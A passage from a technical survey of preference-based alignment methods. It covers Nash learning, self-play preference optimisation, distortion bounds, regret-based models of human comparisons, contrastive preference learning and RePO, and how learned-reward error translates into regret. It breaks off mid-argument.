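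For arbitrary preferences, the method looks for a von Neumann winner by solving a *Markov game*, in which two players act over time, each in their own copy of the environment, and the payoff depends on whose behaviour people prefer. If people's preferences depend only on the final state, each player can separately run an existing algorithm for environments with changing rewards, much as in sparring. For preferences about whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm based on maximum likelihood.

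### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. It replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It then looks for a policy that beats or ties with every other policy, with a KL penalty on distance from the initial model. If two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response, both choosing this policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by switching.

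The approach has an advantage when opinion is closely divided. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three types of people are almost equally common and their pooled preferences form a cycle. If the first type makes up 32.3% of the population, the policy with the highest fitted reward always gives response 1. If that type's share rises to 34.3%, the policy always gives response 2. The equilibrium hardly changes, and gives each response about a third of the time in both cases. (A KL penalty would make RLHF's switch less abrupt.)

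To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues train the policy against a blend of its current version and the initial model. They prove that, for policies simple enough to store as a table, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium, with a KL divergence from it of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps, where τ is the strength of the penalty. In many other game-solving methods, only the average of all past policies converges, so using them would mean storing many copies of a language model.

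They tested the method on text summarisation, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The table shows how often policies trained against different blends beat an RLHF policy.

| Weight on the initial model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
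| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (the opponent is always the initial model) | 14.8% |

The policy in the last row, which had learned only to beat the initial model, did so 94% of the time but usually lost to stronger opponents. The best blend clearly beat RLHF, but Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they did not tune the settings carefully and the two methods learned from different kinds of model. They present the experiment as showing that the method works in practice, not as proof that it is better.

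### Self-play preference optimisation

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplify sparring by using only one player. If two identical players start from the same policy, the symmetry of the game gives them the same losses, so they stay identical and the second is redundant. The practical algorithm, *self-play preference optimisation*, repeats three steps:

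1. Let the current policy produce a stretch of behaviour.
2. Compare it with a queue of recent ones, usually 10 to 100, and use its win rate as its reward.
3. Update the policy with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

If the learning algorithm has total regret R(T) after T rounds, the average of the policies is within 2R(T)/T of a von Neumann winner. For most algorithms this gap shrinks like 1/√T. When one policy clearly beats all the others, it shrinks like 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that doesn't assume a reward function therefore need not be slower when one exists.

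Swamy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on cycles among three options, with simulated populations of different sizes. It found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a learner with a reward model usually ended up choosing only one option. They then trained a simulated four-legged robot on preferences that cycled around a circle, so that every final position lost to positions a little further round. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles. These positions match the von Neumann winner only when averaged over training, because at any one time the robot was heading for a particular part of the circle.

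The algorithm learned at least as efficiently as the reward-model learner in most tasks where a true reward function existed and the answers were accurate. When some answers were flipped at random, it did about as well in some tasks and noticeably worse in others, because a reward model averages out noise. All the preferences were simulated, and the experiments did not include language models.

Swamy and colleagues point out that when a reward function explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner is the policy that maximises it. This does not always hold when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one policy always earns a return of 1, while the only other policy earns 10 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise. The second has a much higher average return, 3.4, but under the Bradley–Terry model it beats the first only 47% of the time, because a win rate depends mostly on how often people prefer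 an outcome and little on how much they prefer it.

### Average utility and distortion

If we can compare the officials' utilities on one scale, the panel has a natural objective: average utility, which is 7.32 for A, 5.25 for B and 5.18 for C. A single utility function exists in this sense, but it doesn't match the majority's choices, and we may not be able to recover it from preference comparisons alone.

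*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons when people's preferences differ. Standard methods follow the Borda count instead, so RLHF without a KL penalty would choose B for the panel. The best achievable average utility is 1.39 times B's. The von Neumann winner does better, with an average utility of 6.26, and the best achievable average is 1.17 times that.

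In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how large this ratio can get. Each person in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses x over y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and a higher β means fewer mistakes. A method's distortion is the largest ratio that any population could produce, given unlimited comparisons.

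If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about β/2 when β is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the formula.

| β | Chance of choosing the best possible response over the worst | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL constraint |
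|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees are worse when people make fewer mistakes, because the mistakes carry the information about how strongly people feel.

The same results apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The top-ranked model could give users much lower average utility than a model ranked below it.

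### Why some loss is unavoidable

Averaging over people would cause no problem if the chance of preferring x to y rose linearly with the difference in utility, because the response with the highest average utility would then win more than half of its comparisons with every other response. But the logistic curve flattens out as the difference grows. With β = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 62%, while a gap of 1 raises it to 99%, so a gap ten times as large produces only about four times the increase. *The Sign Estimator* similarly criticises the standard way of pooling feedback, which can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

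Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to show that no method can avoid the loss. Suppose about a fifth of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The rest give the special response 0 and all the others 0.1. With β = 5, the minority's strong preference cancels out the majority's weak one, so every comparison splits 50:50. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the data don't show which one it is. A method can only guess, and if there are many responses, it will almost always guess wrong.

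Collecting several comparisons from each person could help, because the minority's answers would form a recognisable pattern. However, the bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response. Nash learning and RLHF without a KL constraint both do this.

The proof that Nash learning reaches the limit is short:

1. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
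2. A person's chance of preferring x to y is at most ½ + β × (L × u(x) − ℓ × u(y)). Here L = ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between zero and the largest possible gap.
3. Averaging over people and responses shows that L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best average utility. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

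### Staying close to the initial model

The argument for Nash learning also holds when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the initial model. Under this constraint, RLHF's guarantee no longer holds, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

The problem arises when the data mostly concern responses that the policy cannot use. Suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, X, Y and Z. One person in 5,000 gives Y a utility of 1 and the others 0. Everyone else gives Z a utility of 1, X 0.1 and Y 0. Because a few people strongly prefer Y, it beats Z slightly more often than X does, 0.025% of the time compared with 0.022%. If nearly all the comparisons include Z, which the policy cannot use, the fitted reward ranks Y above X, although X would beat Y 73% of the time.

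If the initial model almost never produces Z, the KL limit restricts the policy mainly to X and Y. RLHF then picks Y, even though X's average utility is 500 times as high (0.1 versus 0.0002). Nash learning picks X because it compares X and Y directly. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in each pair are not sampled independently.

These results are worst cases, and this one requires a lopsided dataset. Developers often collect comparisons of responses sampled from the initial model, so the data and the permitted policies would usually be much more alike. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can get when the two match exactly, and their only lower bound for that case is the one of about β. The results are better evidence that Nash learning is robust than that RLHF does badly in ordinary use.

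### Different responses for different groups

A chatbot can also handle disagreement by responding differently to different people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended Gölz and colleagues' guarantee to groups that the developer specifies in advance, such as older users or parents. The groups can overlap, and each user needs to make only one comparison.

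The algorithm keeps a separate mix of responses for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of their mixes, and the user's comparison updates all of those mixes. With enough data, the earlier bound on distortion holds for every group, measured against the best single mix for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

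No method can improve on the formula when group membership gives no information about people's preferences. When almost all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility using the ratings of people left out of training. They did the same with 1,497 sets of synthetic ratings, in which a language model scored six answers to a question while playing different personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group in each run.

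| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, choosing at random served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised the population's average utility but lowered that of several groups. The theory gives no guarantee when comparisons contain no errors, as in these simulations, but the results were similar with β = 4. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the advantage might be smaller for groups chosen without seeing any.

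This approach would raise the housing panel's average utility from 7.32 to 8.45 if each group of officials could have its own policy. But the agency, like all institutions that make collective decisions, has to adopt one policy for everyone.

### Minimax regret across groups

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a developer who must produce a single policy without knowing each annotator's type. Their method first uses *expectation maximisation*, which alternates between guessing each annotator's type and fitting a policy to each type. It then combines these policies into one by minimising the largest regret of any type.

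This is the minimax regret rule, with groups of people in place of possible utility functions. The calculation for the housing panel follows.

| Group | Regret from A | Regret from B | Regret from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency only | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Efficiency and equity | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Speed only | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Largest | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The rule picks A. If the agency can randomise, choosing A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2 lowers the largest regret to 1.6.

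This protects minorities better than an average or a majority vote, because a group's size makes no difference. For the same reason, a tiny group with extreme preferences could determine the choice. The calculation requires a common scale for utility, as it did for a single official, and an estimate of each group's utility. The method therefore recovers utility for each group and combines the results with a regret rule.

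Chidambaram and colleagues also argue that ordinary pairwise comparisons may not be enough to separate the types. For example, a 50:50 split between two responses could mean that everyone is indifferent or that there are two opposing camps. Feedback on three responses at a time helps because it shows which preferences go together in the same person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws the more general lesson that the result depends on what voters are asked as well as on how their votes are combined.

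### When a fitted utility may be good enough

A supporter of utility recovery can reply that a single score will do little harm if cycles are rare. Recent evidence on their frequency comes mainly from language models, which developers increasingly use as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three models on sets of three answers to the same question and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that cycles were less common in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. Some of the cycles came from models that favoured options in a particular position. Without the models most biased by position, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based measure was no longer statistically significant.

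These rates need a baseline. A judge who tossed a coin for every comparison among three options would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Even a person who fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the options, would produce one about 13% of the time through ordinary mistakes. So a rate of 12% or 15% is compatible with a single utility function and some noise. To show that preferences are cyclic, researchers would have to repeat each comparison and find a cycle in the majority answers.

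None of these figures are for people. They also describe individual judges, whereas the housing panel's cycle came from combining the preferences of officials who were each perfectly consistent. A low rate of cycles in individuals is therefore little evidence that a population's combined preferences have few cycles.

A single score can be unsafe even when preferences contain no cycles. In the example with X, Y and Z, the majority consistently prefers Z to X and X to Y, and RLHF still picks the worst response. The loss comes from pooling people whose preferences differ in strength.

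Recovering utility doesn't require a single score for everyone. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits a mixture of several rankings to a language model's choices and recovers the competing preferences that produced cycles in those choices. This works only if the data has enough structure to tell the rankings apart, which it doesn't when every comparison splits 50:50.

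Knowing who gave each answer helps more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even minimal information about annotators brings a substantial improvement, and that complete feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the policy with the best average reward. The paper also proves that no method that trains directly on comparisons can learn that policy while using data efficiently.

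The heart transplant survey avoided most of these problems by estimating each person's weights before averaging them. In Gölz and colleagues' model, enough answers from each person would reduce the distortion to 1. This is difficult in RLHF because many annotators contribute to one dataset, and each sees only a small fraction of the prompts.

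## Whether people's comparisons report reward or regret

Even when one person gives every answer, it can be unclear whether her comparisons report reward or regret. Suppose she compares two short clips of a delivery van. Most methods assume she prefers the clip in which the van collects more reward, whereas the model of Knox and colleagues assumes she prefers the one closer to optimal behaviour. A learner that makes the wrong assumption can recover the wrong reward function from perfectly accurate answers.

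### Two models of a comparison

A *segment* is a short stretch of behaviour, and its *partial return* is the sum of the rewards within it. The partial-return model is the Bradley–Terry model with partial returns as the scores:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2),

where σ is the logistic function.

The regret model also takes account of what the van could have done and where it ended up. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s onwards under an optimal policy, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the value of the state, both under the same policy. The optimal advantage is therefore A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The model is

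regret of a segment = sum of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] = −(sum of A\*(s, a)),

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

When each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, a segment's regret is the value of its first state minus the sum of its partial return and the value of its last state. Suppose the van is on a straight row of grid cells, five cells from its destination, and every move has a reward of −1.

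| Segment | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the destination | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two moves away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts a 50:50 split between these segments, while the regret model predicts that people choose the first segment 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues give a similar example and suspect that their readers will agree with the regret model.

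The models also treat luck differently. A segment in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but its regret is positive if buying the ticket was a bad bet. The regret formula uses the expected value of each action, so the outcome of the draw doesn't affect the regret.

The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance. The values of the starting states then cancel out, and the values of the final states are zero.

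### What a learner could recover under each model

Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based comparisons contain enough information to find the optimal policies, under three conditions:

1. Every possible pair of segments of some fixed length appears in the data infinitely often.
2. People choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and split evenly when regrets are equal.
3. The learner finds the best fit among all possible reward functions and discount factors.

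The fitted reward function then has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, although the two functions may differ. This is because a perfect fit must rank the segments in the same order as the true reward function. The segments at the top have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. The argument works whether or not people make errors.

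Partial-return comparisons can fail to identify the optimal policies even with unlimited data. Knox and colleagues give three cases.

The first difficulty, which Wang and colleagues also found, concerns gambles. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky action is optimal if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares partial returns without error will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her answers don't show which action is optimal. Someone who compares regrets will prefer the risky action if the win is 11, even in a segment where it loses.

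Another problem arises when a task can end at different times. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect partial-return comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change which policy is best. If each of the van's moves had a reward of 1 instead of −1, the best policy would be never to arrive.

Comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor, because nothing in a single step is discounted. Different discount factors can make different policies optimal.

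The theorem's strength comes from its assumption about the judge. In the gamble, she must have already worked out whether the possible win justifies the risk, and the learner copies her conclusion. Whether people judge this way is an empirical question.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the task. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

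They measured how well each model predicted the answers by its average logarithmic loss on comparisons they had not used to fit it, where a lower loss means better predictions.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Always predicting 50:50 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts people's choices better than the partial return model, but both leave most of the variation unexplained. Ignoring ties, these losses mean that the regret model typically gave the option people chose a probability of 57%, and the partial return model gave it 54%.

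A separate test supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards within a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the comparisons and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were nearly always slightly better. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. If anything, the dataset gave the partial-return model an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, the partial-return model's policies did worse than random driving.

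The study has a limitation for learning people's own goals, because the researchers taught participants the reward function, in dollars. The results show how people compare segments when they know the objective and the map is small. People with vaguer goals, in a setting they understand less well, might compare segments differently.

The regret model is also harder to use, because each change to the estimated reward changes the optimal policy and therefore the regret of every segment. Knox and colleagues avoided repeated planning by assuming that reward was linear in known features and approximating the optimal values from a stored set of policies.

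### When a reward model learns the advantage

If people judge by regret, it may seem surprising that RLHF works at all, since it usually assumes that they judge by reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models have the form

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(sum of g over segment 1 − sum of g over segment 2),

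where g is the reward in one model and the optimal advantage in the other. The usual training procedure looks for whichever g best fits the answers. If the answers follow the regret model, the result approximates the optimal advantage, whatever the developers call it.

Optimising the exact advantage as if it were a reward still gives optimal policies:

1. In every state, the highest available advantage is 0.
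2. The best possible return from any state is therefore 0.
3. A policy achieves this only by taking actions with zero advantage at every step, and those are the optimal actions under the true reward.

Mistaking advantage for reward can even speed up learning, because an advantage shows immediately whether an action was good, while a reward may arrive only at the end. In simulations on 100 grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

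Using a learned advantage function as a reward causes problems when its highest value in a state isn't exactly zero. For the van on the straight road, the true advantage is 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away. A learned function with values of 1.5 and −0.5 fits comparisons of equal-length segments just as well. Driving one cell forwards and one cell back then earns a total of 1 each time, so the best policy under this "reward" is to go back and forth forever.

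More generally, if some loop has a positive total, the optimiser will avoid finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish even when it would be better to continue. Knox and colleagues compared optimising the learned function with taking the action that has the highest learned value in each state. A constant shift does not affect which action that is. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and this rule about loops predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

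One remedy is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for the extra steps. In the experiments, this moved the highest value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues advise against shifting the values to zero by hand, because the shift could change the optimal policy if people had judged by reward.

RLHF usually treats each chatbot reply as a separate decision and ignores its effect on later turns. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. The result also suggests interpreting the score as an advantage. Under that interpretation, the score already includes those later effects, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

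### From the regret model to a policy

If the learned function is an advantage, there is no need to treat it as a reward and optimise it. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go further and learn the policy without learning an advantage function first. They start from a common variant of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a bonus for randomness, whose strength is α. In this setting, the optimal policy π\* satisfies

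π\*(a | s) = e^(A\*(s, a)/α), and therefore A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s).

The logarithm of the policy's probabilities can thus replace the advantage in the regret model. Leaving out the discount factor, this gives

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(α × sum of log π(a | s) over segment 1 − α × sum of log π(a | s) over segment 2).

Training adjusts the policy π to predict people's answers as well as possible. For example, suppose α = 1 and the policy gives each of the two actions in segment 1 a probability of 0.5, and the two in segment 2 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities within each segment gives 0.25 for segment 1 and 0.05 for segment 2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers segment 1 is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. If the person chose segment 2, training makes its actions more likely.

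The method needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Hejna and colleagues prove that it finds the optimal policy for the person's reward function, given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model. A reward function is still implicit, because any policy the method learns is optimal for some reward function. The problem of the van driving back and forth doesn't arise, because the policy's action probabilities in each state must sum to 1 and so can't all shift by a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state.

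Many policies fit limited data equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the policy close to the actions in the data.

They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using comparisons generated by the regret model itself. When the policy was given the arm's exact state and there was one comparison for every two segments, the method did better on five of the six tasks than methods that learn a reward first. When the policy worked from images instead, the two approaches performed roughly equally with the same density of comparisons, but the new method trained about 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

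The more informative test used real people's comparisons of simulated walking robots. Both competing methods in the table learn a reward model and then optimise it. Higher scores are better.

| Robot and dataset | Human comparisons | Preference-based IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
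| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

The method clearly performs best in one case and worst in another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the poor result arose because one person made those comparisons using rules planned in advance, so the answers may not have fit the regret model. This is plausible, but it also shows how much the method depends on people judging as the model assumes. Later work such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) nevertheless builds on the method, citing doubts about reward-based preferences and the computational difficulty of reinforcement learning.

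### Accounting for the policy that produced the behaviour

Contrastive preference learning scores each action as though optimal behaviour followed it. But the segments people compare often come from policies that are far from optimal. Suppose the van makes a good first move, from five cells away to four, and then drives one cell back before continuing to its destination. The first move has no regret under the formula above. If we include what the van actually did next, the journey takes 7 moves instead of 5, and the first move has a regret of 2.

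Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that ignoring this difference leads to *likelihood mismatch*. Two vans might make the same move and end up in different places because one driver is worse. A learner that assumes both drivers were optimal will put the difference down to chance in the environment and misjudge how the environment works. Their solution is to label each segment with the policy μ that produced it and use

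regret = V\*(s) − Q^μ(s, a),

where Q^μ is the expected return from taking action a and then following μ. Lowering the regret of preferred segments has two effects. It makes their actions more likely, and it brings the learned policy closer to the way the preferred behaviour continued.

Kim and colleagues adapt this idea to language models in a method called *regret-based preference optimisation* (RePO). Here the state is the text so far, q, and the action is the next piece of output, o. A KL penalty of strength α keeps the policy close to the initial model π₀. The regret follows from two facts about the optimal policy under this penalty:

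1. Q\*(q, o) − V\*(q) = α log[π\*(o | q)/π₀(o | q)]. The optimal policy raises the probability of outputs that are better than average.
2. Q\*(q, o) − Q^μ(q, o) = α × D(μ, π\*), where D is the discounted total of the KL divergences between μ and π\* at the steps after o. Continuing with μ costs more the further it departs from the optimal policy.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

regret = V\*(q) − Q^μ(q, o) = −α × (log[π\*(o | q)/π₀(o | q)] − D(μ, π\*)).

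DPO uses the logarithm, and Kim and colleagues add D. They estimate D from the rest of the response that people or an AI judge saw. When the probabilities that μ gave to its outputs are unknown, a simplified version treats the observed response as the only one μ could have produced.

Cho and colleagues' original argument about mistaking bad policies for bad luck doesn't apply to text generation, which involves no chance once the model has chosen its next words. Kim and colleagues offer a psychological reason instead. When people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning, they imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done. A partial solution with no mistakes yet may therefore seem bad if it is heading towards a dead end.

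RePO uses regret to model the judge. Unlike the regret bounds of the minimax rule and the online learners, this does not guarantee anything about the chosen policy, which could still have a large loss. Kim and colleagues distinguish their regret, a sum over the steps of one response, from the total that online learning measures. Their regret can even be negative, because the KL penalty stops the optimal policy from always choosing the best output. The other methods in this section also use regret as a model of the judge and not as a guarantee, although contrastive preference learning has been proved to reach the optimal policy given unlimited data.

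### RePO's results

Kim and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on two datasets. The first had about 16,000 pairs of general responses, which GPT-5-mini scored. The second had over 60,000 pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. The table compares RePO with DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from responses labelled good or bad and accounts for people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Arena-Hard measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's responses. The other rows give the percentage of maths problems solved, averaged over five runs.

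| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| | 4 billion | 87.7 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| MATH | 1.7 billion | 48.9 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| | 4 billion | 56.3 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| Minerva | 1.7 billion | 15.1 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
| | 4 billion | 24.6 | 26.8 | 21.7 |

RePO usually beats DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a further test of general responses, RePO had the highest win rate of any method at both model sizes (43.7% and 60.1%). But KTO had a higher average than RePO on all five mathematical tests with the larger model, and on three of the five with the smaller one.

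The comparison also favours RePO on the mathematical tests, because Kim and colleagues searched for good training settings only for RePO and its simplified version. They trained both at ten times the learning rate of the other methods. Settings seem to matter a lot, since DPO scored 63.7% on MATH with the larger model in a separate experiment in the same paper, about seven points higher than in the table.

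Another experiment tested whether RePO already treats unfinished reasoning as worse. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (short pieces of text) from correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs in which the complete solution counted as better. With the smaller model, this raised DPO's score on GSM8K from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%. This is decent evidence that RePO can learn more from the same data.

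RePO's performance is not evidence that people judge by regret, because none of its training labels came from people. In the mathematical data, the label depends only on whether the final answer is right. RePO might work well because comparing the policy with the observed continuation is useful training, regardless of how people judge.

### Whether people can recognise optimal behaviour

A weak chess player cannot tell how far a series of moves falls short of the best ones. If the regret model requires people to know optimal behaviour, it seems to fail in the tasks where we most want a machine to outperform the people judging it. Knox and colleagues (2022) accept that the assumption will be less accurate when people lack expertise.

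Their main reply is that the model can be useful without being exactly true. They designed the delivery task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most positions. The regret model still predicted people's choices better than partial return did. To prefer the van that moves towards its destination, people need only a rough idea of which positions are better. This reply is convincing for everyday tasks, but results from a map with 100 cells provide little evidence about how people judge a long mathematical proof or a company's strategy.

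Another reply, suggested by Kim and colleagues' account, is that people compare behaviour with the best alternative they can imagine. This explains how they can have opinions about unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't make those opinions correct. Suppose the van takes a short cut that the judge mistakes for a dead end. She will report high regret, and a method that treats her answer as an advantage will learn to avoid the short cut. If she had judged only the rewards she saw, the learner could have found the short cut by itself.

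The main benefit of recovering utility is that a computer does the search for a good policy. Relying on people's judgements of regret loses some of that benefit, because someone who reports regret has already done part of the search herself. Her mistakes about how to reach a goal then get mixed up with her preferences about the goal.

The opposite mistake is to read people's answers as advantages when they judge by reward. A method that does this will choose whatever gives the most immediate reward. The standard approach of fitting a function and then optimising it is safer when the designer doesn't know how people judge. It is correct if they report reward, and the 2023 analysis shows that it often works if they report regret, provided that errors about when to finish a task are controlled.

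A designer can also try to influence how people judge. Knox and colleagues think people can assess either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. In short tasks with little randomness, showing two complete attempts from the same starting point may be simplest, because the two models then make the same prediction.

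## How accurate a learned reward must be for a good decision

Every learned reward contains errors, even when the designer has correctly guessed how people compare options. Most of these errors may not change the decision, but one large error can lead to the worst available choice.

### From reward error to regret

If the learned reward is within ε of the true reward on every available option, choosing the highest-scoring option gives a regret of at most 2ε, because the learned reward overrates that option by at most ε and underrates the best one by at most ε. Regret can come very close to this limit. If an option worth 7 scores 6 and an option worth 5.01 scores 6.01, then ε is 1 and choosing the second option gives a regret of 1.99.

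If the best option leads all the others by more than 2ε, the regret is zero. The housing official with w = 0.4 values policies B, C and A at 7, 6.8 and 5.2, so errors below 0.1 can't change the choice. Somewhat larger errors might lead the agency to pick C, but the regret would be only 0.2. Telling nearly equal options apart requires a very accurate reward, but confusing them does little harm.

Training a reward model minimises the average error over the data, and rare options count for very little in that average, so training doesn't limit the error on every option. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question briefly, at length or with an invented fact.

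| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| Long | 39.9% | 4 | 4 |
| Invented | 0.1% | 0 | 10 |

The average error is only 0.01, because the one mistake affects a thousandth of the data. But the chatbot will always give the invented answer, with a regret of 5.

### Coverage and pessimism

To connect average error with regret, let γ² be the mean squared error and p an option's share of the data. That option adds p × (its error)² to the mean squared error, so this product cannot exceed γ². The option's error is therefore at most γ/√p = γ√C, where C = 1/p is its *coverage coefficient*. In the example, γ is about 0.32 and the invented answer has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, so the bound on its error is about 10, which matches its actual error.

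When there are many prompts, a policy's coverage coefficient is an average over them. For each prompt, we take the response that the policy would choose and divide 1 by the probability of that response in the data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove that always choosing the highest-scoring response has a regret of at most

2γ√(C − 1),

where C is calculated from the rarest response that any candidate reward function could rank first for each prompt. They subtract each prompt's average error before calculating γ, since an error shared by all the responses to a prompt cannot affect the choice.

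A *pessimistic* rule instead ranks policies by their estimated value minus a penalty of γ√(C − 1), using each policy's own C. In the example, the penalty lowers the brief answer's score from 5 to 4.74, the long answer's from 4 to 3.61, and the invented answer's from 10 to 0.01, so the rule picks the brief answer.

The proof resembles the one for 2ε. If we ignore a constant that is the same for every policy, each policy's true value is within one penalty of its estimate. Therefore

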